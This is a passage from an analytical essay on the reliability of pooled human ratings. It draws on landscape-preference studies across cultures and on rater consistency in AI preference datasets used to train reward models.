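The longest check on a pooled scenic rating comes from Dennis, a town on Cape Cod. Palmer (2024) describes the original survey in *The Perception of Landscape Visual Quality by Environmental Professionals and Local Citizens*. A local committee chose 56 scenes to represent the town's range of landscapes. The researchers invited residents from a random sample of registered voters, and 69 sorted photographs of the scenes by scenic quality. They used a forced sort, in which each person must put a set number of photographs in each pile.

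Over the next decade, developers turned much of the town's forest into housing. *Stability of landscape perceptions in the face of landscape change* (Palmer, 1997) compared residents' perceptions at the start and end of that decade and found "substantial stability". For the 20-year follow-up, reported in *Using spatial metrics to predict scenic perception in a changing landscape* (Palmer, 2004), researchers photographed the original views again and surveyed another sample of residents. A model based on landscape measurements predicted about half of the variation in scenic ratings and worked about as well as it had 20 years earlier.

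Both the views and the population had changed, so the results suggest that the town's average taste was durable. They are weak evidence about individuals, because the later survey used a new sample and residents could have changed their minds in opposite directions without moving the average. A forced sort also gives every person the same overall mean, so if the follow-ups also used one, they could not have detected a general feeling that Dennis had become uglier.

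### How many people judge an AI response

There is no standard panel size for AI preference data. Hwang and colleagues used two experts per comparison, Chua and colleagues used three people per prompt, and *Same Words, Different Judgments* used panels of eight to ten. Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset has at least ten raters for some of its prompts.

If individual raters' scores correlated at 0.40, averages from two, three and ten raters would have reliabilities of 0.57, 0.67 and 0.87. Agreement can be much weaker, as in *Two Emojis of Difference*, where the three raters' scores correlated at about 0.17. That implies a reliability of 0.38 for each text's average score.

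Majority votes are fragile in small panels, too. Suppose that 60% of a large population prefer answer A. A randomly chosen panel will sometimes have a majority for B:

| Panel size | Chance that the panel's majority picks B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 101 | 2% |

Going from one rater to five barely helps when the public is almost evenly divided. If the public splits 90–10, the majority of five raters would pick the less popular side less than 1% of the time.

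Training a reward model does not require a large panel for every pair, because the model learns from many pairs at once. If thousands of people each judge a different pair, and most choose the answer with better sources, the model can learn that preference. Daniel and Boster's equations similarly pooled information across slides. But with only one judgment per pair, a developer cannot tell whether an unexpected choice reflects divided public opinion, one rater's unusual taste or a misclick.

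### Agreement with oneself

Brielmann and Pelli tested how consistent individuals are by having another 59 people rate 45 photographs twice, in two blocks. The squared correlation between a person's first and second ratings averaged 0.77, or a correlation of about 0.88. People may have remembered some of their first answers, so the figure would probably be lower after a few weeks. When the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged AI answers again after three days, they favored the same response 68% of the time.

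Kramer and colleagues describe self-agreement as an upper bound on how much raters can agree with one another. If two people have identical tastes but each person's ratings correlate at only 0.60 with their own earlier ratings, the two sets of ratings will correlate at about 0.60 with each other. A low correlation between raters could therefore mean that their tastes differ or that their ratings are inconsistent, and a researcher cannot tell which without repeat ratings.

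Repeats are a poor way to improve the average itself. If each of k people rates every item m times, and t is the correlation between one person's repeated ratings, the reliability of the average becomes

r / (r + (t − r)/k + (1 − t)/(k m))

If r is 0.40 and t is 0.88, ten people who each rate once give a reliability of 0.87. Having the same ten rate everything again raises it only to 0.88, while adding ten new people raises it to 0.93. A second rating from the same person averages out some slips but still reflects that person's taste. So a researcher with money for more ratings should spend most of it on new people and repeat only enough items to measure self-agreement.

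### Answers that may not be preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the answers in AI preference data do not reflect real preferences. They draw on two older bodies of research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times often correlated only weakly. Many people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists, notably Paul Slovic, found that people also build preferences on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Someone may choose A over B and then give B the higher score, or react differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% death rate. Unlike a non-attitude, a preference constructed this way still carries some information about what the person cares about.

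To look for both, Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, in which people scored AI answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the cutoff was 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences in both datasets.

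By this count, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Both figures probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, the team matched prompts rather than answers, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had virtually identical answers. In the other 71, the rater gave different scores to different answers, which is not a contradiction.

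The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the team judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. One of the four compares a question about how a school records grades with a question about students' personal details. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, people scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 106 cases, as the team expected, but the headline figure counts these cases as inconsistent.

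The three remaining pairs make the same request in different words, and they are better evidence. People's two scores differed by more than 15 points 29.2% of the time and by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. What this did to the average depended on the pair. For two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the differences canceled, and the means were 48.2 and 49.3. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the means were 79.6 and 64.7. A larger panel would not have closed that gap, because the wording moved people in the same direction. (It is also possible that raters saw a real difference between ignoring alarms and suppressing automatic shutdowns.)

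Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%. The appendix reports many more similar pairs at the same 0.9 cutoff (43,933), of which 54.9% were inconsistent. The median seems to come from this larger pool, though the paper doesn't explain why the two pools differ. The rate in the larger pool hardly changes with the cutoff, from 54.0% at a similarity of 0.60 to 54.8% for identical prompts. If people were inconsistent about equivalent content, one would expect the rate to fall as the pairs became more alike. The flat rate would make sense if many pairs shared a prompt but had different answers, so the 56.4% is weak evidence that people contradict themselves.

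### Four kinds of inconsistent answer

The team looked more closely at 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to exactly the same prompt and answer from the same model. They sorted the cases by hand:

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A reply to "Hello" that scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, 87 and 54 |
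| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeated the question, 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | An answer that agreed with a political statement, 63 and 85 |

A measurement artifact is an error in the rating process, such as misreading the answer or the scale.

The team had already selected these cases for being inconsistent, so, as it acknowledges, the 57% doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among PRISM ratings. The sorting also depended on a judgment about whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk counted as non-attitudes, as did seven of the eight involving factual questions. None of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative and other tasks did.

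This fits poorly with the paper's larger concern about value judgments. If raters score greetings at random, a reward model may learn nothing useful about greetings, but the harm is limited. The constructed preferences are more worrying because they occur where an answer could reasonably seem balanced to a rater one day and evasive the next.

### Removing inconsistent raters

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis, they used a different measure of inconsistency. They had three AI models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. They then compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings were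 no more alike within a theme than in a random set.

Variation in a rater's ratings within a theme is a doubtful measure of inconsistency. A theme such as privacy can include both harmless and dangerous questions, so a careful rater who tells them apart will give widely varying ratings, while someone who marks them all as equally harmful will look more consistent.

The team then dropped the half of the raters with the higher ratios, repeatedly drew five of the remaining raters per prompt, and labeled a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. The appendix reports that this changed the labels of 17 prompts compared with samples from all the raters, and that keeping only the more inconsistent half changed 11. The appendix doesn't show how the 18.6% follows from these counts. The raters with lower ratios also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so removing the others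 makes the panel stricter. That could correct an error or exclude people who sincerely see less harm.

One objection is that developers already have statistical models that can handle such patterns, for example by giving each rater a separate reliability level. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a single noise model would obscure the difference between having no preference and having one that depends on the wording, and that inconsistency in PluriHarms tends to go in one direction. The second point is weaker, since a richer model could include a term for each rater's leniency. But no model can distinguish an absent preference from a weak one using only one answer per person, so there is still good reason to collect repeat ratings even if the proposed categories are wrong.

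The team argues against inattention as the explanation for inconsistent ratings, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the type of content. But someone can pass a check and then skim a boring greeting, and an inattentive rater can produce the same scores as one with no preference. The remedy for a developer may be similar either way.

The biggest gap in the argument is a practical question that Ghafouri and colleagues leave open, whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent raters makes a reward model better. Measuring inconsistency is still worthwhile, but developers have little reason to remove raters because of it until someone tests the effect on new people's judgments.

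### Raters under strain

Even steady, attentive raters may judge differently when they are tired or upset. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that these effects will average out if raters' states vary independently around a stable preference, but not if they shift in the same direction. For example, they suggest that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation.

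If a fraction f of judgments come from people in a state that raises their chance of choosing a certain answer by δ, the pooled share for that answer rises by f × δ. With 20% of judgments affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Adding raters who work under the same conditions makes the 53% estimate more precise but doesn't remove the shift. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores would grow from 0 to about 0.12, and training could then amplify it.

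Shared conditions, such as strain, can also make a panel less informative than its size suggests. If raters work in groups of n, and judgments within a group correlate at ρ, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers as an illustration, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who see violent and abusive material every day.

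Beauty ratings offer only slight support for the idea. Brielmann and Pelli found that people in a better mood gave somewhat higher ratings (a correlation of 0.20), but they asked about mood after the task, so the photographs may have influenced it. A mood that raises every rating equally would not change the order of the photographs or anyone's choice between two of them. The researchers got equivalent results when they repeated their main analyses with only each person's first 100 ratings, so fatigue seems to have mattered little in the roughly half-hour task. Months of reading distressing conversations could well have a larger effect.

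### A procedure for a preference study

A sensible start is a pilot in which 20 or so people all rate the same sample of items, including some close calls. Their average pairwise correlation gives an estimate of r, and rearranging the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability R:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

A reliability of 0.90 requires 14 raters if r is 0.40 and 44 if r is 0.17. Where possible, researchers should recruit raters from different workplaces and regions, so that one employer's instructions or working conditions do not affect them all.

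In the main study, each person should see the items in a new random order. If everyone reaches the same item at the end of a long session, fatigue will distort its average. Random order spreads this effect over all the items and lets the researcher measure it by comparing early with late judgments. For paired choices, the researcher should also randomize which answer appears first.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, in another session if possible and otherwise with at least 20 items in between. In their example, five people rate 2,000 items each at 50 cents a rating, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They advise at least 15 to 20 repeats per person to estimate individual consistency. Many raters rate far fewer items than in this example. In Community Alignment, people made about 65 comparisons each on average, so 5–8% would mean only three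 to five repeats. That is enough to estimate self-agreement for the whole panel but far too few to justify excluding anyone. Even with 20 repeats, a person whose true self-agreement is 80% could easily score anywhere from 65% to 95%.

Studies should report the number of raters per item, the reliability of the average, the typical correlation between two raters, and how well raters agree with their own earlier ratings, along with the time between repeats. Suppose two studies each have 60 raters, a reliability of 0.95, and a typical correlation of only 0.24 between two raters. In the first study, people's ratings correlate at 0.85 with their own earlier ratings. Their tastes are stable but differ widely, so the average will suit many of them badly. In the second, that correlation is only 0.30. People's answers are mostly unstable, and the average reflects most of the small part that is stable.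 More raters would make either average more reliable, but only the second study needs a clearer question.

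## Comparing the averages of different cultures

A reliable average holds for the population the raters came from. People in another country might produce an equally reliable average that ranks the same scenes differently. Many landscape researchers have nevertheless expected tastes to agree worldwide, because they think evolution gave all humans a liking for certain kinds of land.

### The case for a universal taste

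The ecologist Gordon Orians proposed the savanna hypothesis in 1980. Early humans spent much of their history on the East African savanna, which is grassland with scattered trees and shrubs. It offered food and water, long views for spotting predators, and trees to climb or hide behind. People who felt drawn to such places would have left more descendants than people drawn to deserts, so the feeling could have become part of human nature. Rathmann, Korpela and Stojakowits (2022), in *Pleistocene Hypothesis*, describe a quick emotional reaction that prompts people to approach or avoid a place. They add that experience and learning can override it, so the theory doesn't require every adult to prefer savanna.

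The geographer Jay Appleton put less weight on any one habitat. Appleton argued in 1975 that people like places where they can see without being seen. A good view (prospect) helps them find food and notice danger, and cover (refuge) protects them, so the edge of a wood above a meadow should appeal to almost anyone. The psychologists Rachel and Stephen Kaplan started from the need for information. In their preference matrix, people like scenes that they can make sense of and that invite them to explore:

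| | At a glance | Further into the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Making sense of it | Coherence: the parts fit together | Legibility: it looks easy to find the way |
| Exploring it | Complexity: there is plenty to look at | Mystery: a bend in the path promises more |

According to Hägerhäll, Ode Sang and colleagues (2018) in *Do Humans Really Prefer Semi-open Natural Landscapes?*, the common expectation that people everywhere prefer moderately to highly open land comes from these theories.

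In 1982, John Balling and John Falk tested the savanna hypothesis in the United States by showing people photographs of savanna, desert, rainforest, deciduous forest and coniferous forest. The raters ranged in age from 8 to 70 and over, because an inborn taste should be clearest in children, before experience changes it. The preference for savanna appeared in childhood and declined with age. Synek and Grammer add in *Evolutionary Aesthetics* that none of the raters had ever been to a tropical savanna and that every age group liked desert least. Green savanna also scored higher than savanna in the dry season, which suggests that greenness mattered as well as openness.

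The raters in Falk and Balling's later study in Nigeria (2010) were college students and secondary-school pupils from rainforest and mangrove areas. Most of the pupils had no experience of any other landscape, but the raters still chose savanna as the best place to live. American children might have liked savanna because it looks like a park, but the Nigerian result is harder to explain that way.

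Synek and Grammer found partial support among 188 children in Vienna, who rated computer-generated landscapes that varied in tree number and hill height. Children aged about 11 liked low hills with few trees best, while those aged about 15 preferred mountains and trees. But low, sparsely wooded land was also one of the landscapes these children knew from home.

In Ke-Tsung Han's 2007 study, by contrast, American university students liked tundra and coniferous forest most of six biomes, and desert and grassland least. Some later researchers describe the grassland pictures as savanna. The label matters because the savanna hypothesis predicts a liking for grass with scattered trees and hiding places, which bare grass lacks. Han's raters were also adults, so the result is weaker evidence against an inborn taste that fades with age.

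Moura, Ferreira Júnior and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of the Evolutionary Past on the Mind*, ran a broader test in northeastern Brazil. They compared 189 city students with 50 people from the Caatinga, a dry region that looks like savanna, and 82 people from a village beside seasonal Atlantic forest. Everyone rated 14 photographs from 1 to 10, two for each type of landscape. The mean ratings were:

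| Landscape | City students | Caatinga | Atlantic forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainforest | 8.94 | 9.37 | 8.85 |
| Coniferous forest | 8.16 | 8.82 | 8.44 |
| Savanna | 7.41 | 7.55 | 7.46 |
| Tundra | 7.29 | 6.43 | 6.29 |
| Deciduous forest | 7.01 | 7.26 | 6.95 |
| Desert | 6.91 | 6.54 | 5.94 |
| City | 6.65 | 7.44 | 7.32 |

All three groups liked rainforest best, although none of them lived near one. Moura and colleagues call this conclusive evidence against an evolved preference for savanna. That claim is too strong for a study of one country with two pictures per landscape. They acknowledge that media coverage of the Amazon may have taught Brazilians to admire rainforest.

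The table also shows how much a correlation can depend on a few popular scenes. The students' mean ratings correlate at 0.86 with those of villagers from the Caatinga and at 0.81 with those of villagers from the Atlantic forest. Without rainforest and coniferous forest, the correlations drop to −0.10 and 0.03. The students and villagers all find those two forests the most attractive, but they hardly agree about the rest.

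Rathmann and colleagues accept that the evidence for the savanna hypothesis is only partial. They suggest that people's liking for open, park-like land was renewed when early Europeans lived on Ice Age steppes. Other researchers think that humans evolved in closed forest, or in a mixture of forest and grassland. Because there are so many possible ancestral homes, evolutionary theory can explain a liking for almost any green landscape after the fact, which makes it a poor way to predict whether two particular populations will agree.

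### Averages that correlate and still differ

Most researchers have compared cultures by correlating two groups' mean ratings. Kaplan and Herbert (1987), in *Cultural and sub-cultural comparisons in preferences for natural settings*, also looked at individual scenes. They showed 60 color slides of a eucalyptus forest in Western Australia to 145 American students, 120 Australian students and 74 members of a Western Australian wildflower society. People saw each slide for ten seconds and rated how much they liked it from 1 to 5.

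| Groups compared | Correlation of means | Scenes with significantly different ratings |
|---|---|---|
| American and Australian students | 0.84 | 28 of 60 |
| Australian students and wildflower society | 0.81 | 33 of 60 |
| American students and wildflower society | 0.65 | Not reported |

All three groups favored lush scenes with water and mature forest, and all three gave a partly restored bauxite mine a mean of 1.5, the lowest in the set. But the two student groups differed significantly on almost half of the scenes.

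Both findings can be true. The correlation is unaffected by the Australian students' higher average (0.17 points), and gaps of a few tenths of a point barely lower it when ratings run from 1.5 to around 4. A significance test looks at one scene at a time and can detect such small gaps if the groups are large. If people's ratings of one scene have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the gap between the student groups is

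√(1/145 + 1/120) ≈ 0.12

so any gap larger than about 0.24 is significant.

A simple model reproduces the counts. Suppose that each group's means have a standard deviation of 0.5 across the scenes. With a correlation of 0.84, the gaps between the groups then have a standard deviation of

0.5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.84)) ≈ 0.28

around the average gap of 0.17. If the gaps follow a normal curve, Australians should give significantly higher ratings to about 24 scenes and Americans to about 4, and the gap should exceed half a point on about 8. Kaplan and Herbert found 24, 4 and 8. (Both standard deviations are assumptions, and other values would fit less well.) Under the same assumptions, the averages of two separate samples of American students would correlate at about 0.97, so sampling error explains little of the shortfall from 1.

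Most of the gaps between the student groups were small. The gaps between the two Australian groups were larger, and about 15 of the 33 reached half a point. Many of these gaps involved pine plantations, which had caused a bitter local dispute because pines are not native. Members of the wildflower society disliked scenes with pines or farmland, which the students didn't mind. Someone deciding where to plant pines would learn more from those scenes than from the correlation of 0.81.

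The comparison suggests that people's preferences can differ as much by interest in native plants as by nationality. But the society's members were also older than the students, so age may explain some of the difference.

Kaplan and Herbert also looked for sets of scenes that the same people tended to rate higher or lower together. The Australian students' ratings formed three sets, which matched familiar local landscapes: eucalyptus forest, dry scrub, and cleared or grazed land. The Americans' ratings formed five sets, based more on openness and the texture of the ground. The two groups may therefore have liked the same scenes for different reasons. This part of the study is less reliable, because a common rule for the method requires at least five raters per scene, or 300 in each group.

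Earlier comparisons of similar cultures had produced correlations in the same range. Kaplan and Herbert cite a 1976 study by Zube and Mills, in which two groups of Australians and a group of American landscape-architecture students rated Australian scenes. The groups' mean ratings correlated at 0.76 to 0.89. Zube and Pitt later found lower correlations when they compared West Indians with Americans and Yugoslavs on scenes of the Virgin Islands. In a 1999 meta-analysis of demographic effects, Arthur Stamps found that most groups' average preferences correlate strongly. However, a meta-analysis covers only the groups that researchers have studied, and Hägerhäll and colleagues note that most landscape studies have used urban Western raters.

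Two groups can also rank scenes in the same order but disagree about whether they like them. Yang and Kaplan had 550 Koreans and 110 Western tourists rate 40 photographs of designed landscapes in Korea from 1 to 5. Both groups ranked four kinds of scene in the same order, with Japanese-style water scenes first and Korean-style rock scenes last. But the tourists' mean rating for the rock scenes was 3.12, while the Koreans' was 2.46, which is below the middle of the scale. The shared order is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the tourists' two lowest means differed by only 0.01.

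### Seven populations and nine landscapes

Hägerhäll and colleagues tested the preference for half-open land on people whom earlier studies had mostly missed. Their 140 participants came from five indigenous communities and two Swedish universities. Linguists who knew the communities adapted the question to each language:

| Population | Home environment | People | Question, in English translation |
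|---|---|---|---|
| Jahai | Mountain rainforest, Malaysia | 17 | Which place is the best place to dwell in? |
| Lokono | Forest and savanna, Suriname | 25 | Where do you want to live? |
| Makalero | Forested mountains, East Timor | 19 | On which land do you want to dwell? |
| Makasae | Coastal city, East Timor | 15 | On which land do you want to build your house? |
| Wayuu | Mostly semi-desert, Colombia | 20 | Where do you prefer to live? |
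| Landscape-architecture students | Southern Sweden | 21 | Choose the picture that shows where you would rather dwell |
| Humanities students | Southern Sweden | 23 | The same |

The researchers created one landscape on a computer and varied the height of its hills and the density of its vegetation. Three levels of each gave nine pictures, all with the same light, weather and plant species. Each person saw all 36 possible pairs on printed sheets and chose one picture from each pair. At the end, each person picked the picture that looked most like the land where they grew up.

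The team analyzed the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, but broke each picture's score into parts:

score = density effect + hill effect + interaction

The interaction allows the appeal of dense vegetation to depend on how hilly the scene is. If it is zero, adding trees changes the score by the same amount in flat and hilly scenes.

The interaction was not significant in any of the five indigenous groups. All five preferred the densest vegetation and generally flatter land. The interaction was significant in both Swedish groups, and their most popular picture was the one with medium hills and medium vegetation. The preference for half-open land was statistically significant only among the landscape-architecture students. Those students had also studied theories of environmental psychology, so their choices are weak evidence of an inborn taste.

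The study seriously challenges the claim that everyone prefers half-open land, but it provides much less evidence about what non-Western people prefer. Each group had only 15 to 25 members, and none was a random sample. The 21 landscape-architecture students made 756 choices, but each student's 36 choices reflect one person's taste. The published model has no term for the individual, so its significance tests probably make the results look more certain than they are. A non-significant interaction among 15 people also doesn't show that the true interaction is zero.

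It is also hard to tell which difference between the populations produced the result. All five indigenous groups live in the tropics and both Swedish groups in a cool country, so climate could explain it as well as culture. The Jahai, for example, regard forest as "cool" and therefore healthy. The groups also differed in schooling, sex ratio and mean age, which ranged from 24 among the humanities students to 67 among the Lokono. Hägerhäll and colleagues suggest that students who are used to surveys may work out how the pictures differ and choose the most balanced one.

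The groups might have agreed more if the question had been about beauty rather than dwelling. People who gather food or herd goats may think of shade, water and pasture when they choose a home, while a student who will never depend on the land may choose the nicest view. The researchers asked about dwelling partly because "preference" alone is vague, and partly because the evolutionary theories are about places to live.

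### Familiarity

Some of these preferences could come from attachment to familiar landscapes. Hägerhäll and colleagues counted the people whose favorite picture was also the one most like their childhood home. The share was 60% among the Lokono, 53% among both the Makasae and the Jahai, 18% among the Makalero, 15% among the Wayuu and 9–10% among the Swedes. Picking a favorite at random from the nine pictures would produce a match about 11% of the time, so only the first three groups clearly favored the familiar.

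Even when people prefer landscapes that resemble home, familiarity may not be the reason. A Jahai who likes forest for its shade, for example, would also choose a picture that resembles home. The Wayuu result is more informative, because the Wayuu come from a region with little vegetation and still preferred the densest vegetation. Plants may be especially attractive where they are scarce.

Other studies have also found no simple link between familiarity and preference. In Brazil, none of Moura and colleagues' three groups liked its home landscape best. The wildflower society's members presumably knew pines as well as the Australian students did, but liked them less. In Yang and Kaplan's study, ratings of preference and familiarity correlated at 0.81 among Koreans and 0.51 among tourists, yet Koreans gave their lowest ratings to their own country's style. People may call a scene familiar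 partly because they like it, which would raise such correlations. Researchers therefore can't assume that local raters will favor local scenes, and should measure familiarity separately.

### Recent comparisons of countries

Van Ruymbeke, Zanni and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing the view*, found broad agreement about farm landscapes among 836 people in Flanders (northern Belgium), Hungary and the United Kingdom. A photo editor altered one picture of an English farm to vary its crops, field boundaries, machinery, buildings, solar panels and wind turbines. Each person made nine choices, each time picking one of two versions or rejecting both. Every version came with a stated increase in the monthly food bill. People in all three places preferred more varied farmland, and the three groups differed mostly in how strong their preferences were.

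In the fitted model, replacing a single crop with a highly diverse landscape raised a picture's score by 2.65 in Flanders, 1.87 in the United Kingdom and 1.28 in Hungary. Each extra euro on the food bill also lowered the score about half as much in Hungary as in Flanders (0.099 against 0.192), so the smaller diversity figure does not mean that Hungarians cared only half as much about diversity. Dividing the diversity figure by the price figure gives about €13 a month in Hungary and €14 in Flanders, after adjusting for local prices. This calculation is rough because it ignores differences between individuals, but it shows that the two groups made similar trade-offs. Bradley-Terry scores can be misread in the same way, because a larger gap between two scores can mean that people in a group hold the same tastes but choose more consistently.

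The agreement covers three European samples that were younger and better educated than the general population. Before choosing, people also read that the study was about ecological agriculture, which may have made diverse farmland seem like the right answer. But the result fits *Preferences for European agrarian landscapes* (2014), a meta-analysis in which people most preferred mixed land cover, historic buildings and livestock. It also found that preferences varied with population density and income.

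Differences within a country may matter as much as differences between countries. For *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,000 people in Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Singapore and the United States to compare pairs of street photographs from five cities on ten questions, including which street looked safer, livelier or more beautiful. The team then compared groups, such as men and women or people with high and low scores for extraversion, and found 15 significant differences within single countries and four in the combined sample.

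These counts don't show that people differ more within countries than between them. The four differences in the combined sample are also between groups such as men and women, not between countries. The other 15 are spread over five countries, an average of three per country, which is fewer than the four in the combined sample. Ten questions and ten ways of grouping people allow hundreds of comparisons, so 19 significant differences is a small number.

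Quintana and colleagues also report that the countries' median scores were similar. This is partly because raters chose between paired pictures, so every win for one picture was a loss for another, and the scores center on roughly the same value in every country. A better test would correlate two countries' scores picture by picture and compare the result with the correlation between random halves of each country's raters. If the countries correlated at 0.70, national differences would be large if the halves correlated at 0.95, but most of the apparent difference would be noise if the halves correlated at only 0.72.

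The study also suggests that people don't always favor home. Residents of Santiago rated the other four cities 0.48 standard deviations more beautiful than their own. Nigerians found Abuja safer and livelier than the other cities, but less beautiful.

Comparable evidence about AI answers is scarce, although Zhang and colleagues' five-country survey likewise found wide variation within countries and little between them.

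### When the mix of raters picks the winner

If groups do disagree, their shares of the panel can decide which item has the higher pooled average. Suppose group A gives scene X a mean of 4.0 and scene Y a mean of 3.2, while group B gives them 2.0 and 3.4. If a fraction p of the raters belong to A, the pooled averages are

X: 4.0p + 2.0(1 − p) = 2.0 + 2.0p

Y: 3.2p + 3.4(1 − p) = 3.4 − 0.2p

X wins when 2.2p is greater than 1.4, which means that A must supply more than about 64% of the raters.

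| Share of raters from A | Pooled average of X | Pooled average of Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.60 | 3.34 | Y |
| 50% | 3.00 | 3.30 | Y |
| 70% | 3.40 | 3.26 | X |
| 90% | 3.80 | 3.22 | X |

Everyone's opinions stay the same from row to row. The threshold is between 50% and 100% because B's preference for Y (1.4 points) is stronger than A's preference for X (0.8 points).

Splitting the panel at random would not reveal the problem. If 700 of 1,000 raters belong to group A, then 67% to 73% of the raters in a random half will nearly always come from A. Both halves will usually put X first, so over many scenes their averages will correlate almost perfectly. The average is reliable for this mix of raters, but a team that recruited equally from both groups would find that Y wins.

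Hägerhäll and colleagues avoided this problem by analyzing each population separately. Of their 140 participants, 96 came from the indigenous groups, so a pooled average would have leaned toward dense forest. If 96 had been Swedes instead, the average might have leaned toward half-open land and seemed to confirm the theory.

Researchers can weight their raters to match a target population, but they first have to choose one. Weighting countries by population would give India more than 20 times as much influence as Italy, while weighting them equally would give each Italian far more influence than each Indian. Neither method removes the disagreement between countries, so a study should report the group means alongside the pooled average.

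### Checking that groups answer the same question

Comparing the averages of different cultures assumes that every group understood the question in the same way. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. It holds if people with the same underlying opinion tend to give the same answer, whatever group they belong to. If it fails, two groups' averages can differ even when their underlying opinions are the same.

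Hägerhäll and colleagues' work shows how hard it is to ask the same question in different languages. The English word "live" can mean being alive or having a home, while Swedish has a separate word for each. In Makasae, the researchers had to ask about building a house. The Jahai traditionally made camps that lasted a few months at most, so a question about a permanent home would mean something different to them. The adapted questions were probably clearer than literal translations, but they weren't identical. For instance, the Jahai judged which place was best, while the Lokono said where they wanted to live.

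Besides the difficulty of translation, raters may interpret the same word differently. Quintana and colleagues deliberately left "safe" undefined, as is usual in such studies, and acknowledge that it could refer to crime or to traffic. If people in one city think of crime and people in another think of traffic, their scores for the same street are not comparable.

One common test requires several questions about the same opinion. Researchers assume that each answer follows the equation

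answer = starting level + slope × underlying liking + error

Researchers fit this model to each group separately, then require the groups to have the same slopes, and then the same starting levels. If a requirement makes the model fit clearly worse, the groups probably use at least one question differently. If the slopes differ, a one-point gap between scenes represents different amounts of liking in the two groups. If only the starting levels differ, researchers can compare the gaps between scenes but not the groups' overall averages.

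In this invented example, two groups answer three questions about a valley, and the slopes are equal:

| Question | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How beautiful is it? | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| How much would you like to visit? | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| How much would you like to live there? | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

A real difference in liking should lower all three of group B's answers by about the same amount. The gap on the last question is one point larger than on the other two, perhaps because people in group B thought about the lack of jobs. A researcher who dropped that question, or let its starting level differ between the groups, would estimate a gap of 0.2 instead of the 0.53 that comes from averaging all three.

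If people in group B avoid high ratings on every question, all the gaps will be similar, and the test cannot distinguish this habit from a difference in taste. Such a habit could explain the Australian students' extra 0.17 points in Kaplan and Herbert's study. Under the model used above, removing that gap would still leave about 23 scenes with significant differences, so scale use alone would not explain the disagreement.

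When a study has only one question, researchers can test its translation by randomly assigning bilingual people to a language. Hägerhäll and colleagues questioned the Wayuu in Spanish, so a follow-up could show a bilingual group the same pictures and question half in Spanish and half in Wayuu. If the halves differed by more than chance, the wording would be the cause, because the people and pictures would otherwise be alike. An AI developer could do the same with instructions to pick the "better" or less "harmful" answer, while keeping the answers in one language. Bilingual people may not understand a question exactly as monolingual people do, so passing this test would make a translation more credible but wouldn't prove that it works for everyone.

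## Comparing experts with the public

Among Australians, an interest in native plants affected ratings of the forest about as much as nationality did. Professional training might have a similar effect, which matters because specialists often judge on the public's behalf. Landscape architects assess scenery for government agencies, and AI developers pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to compare answers. Researchers comparing experts' taste in landscapes with the public's have found everything from almost no agreement to almost complete agreement.

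### From zero correlation to 0.96

The lowest figure comes from a 1978 experiment by Gregory Buhyoff and others. Kaplan and Herbert report that the landscape architects' preferences correlated close to zero with those of the lay groups. In another part of the work, described by Wellman and colleagues, including Buhyoff, a panel of landscape architects tried to predict how students would rate a set of slides, and their predictions were far off. After reading what the students had written about their likes and dislikes, the architects tried again and were generally accurate, even if their own tastes were different.

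The highest correlation, 0.96, comes from Dennis, the Cape Cod town whose residents sorted photographs of 56 local scenes. Palmer compared the average ratings of 69 residents with those of 67 professionals from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, a federal agency that manages many coastal projects.

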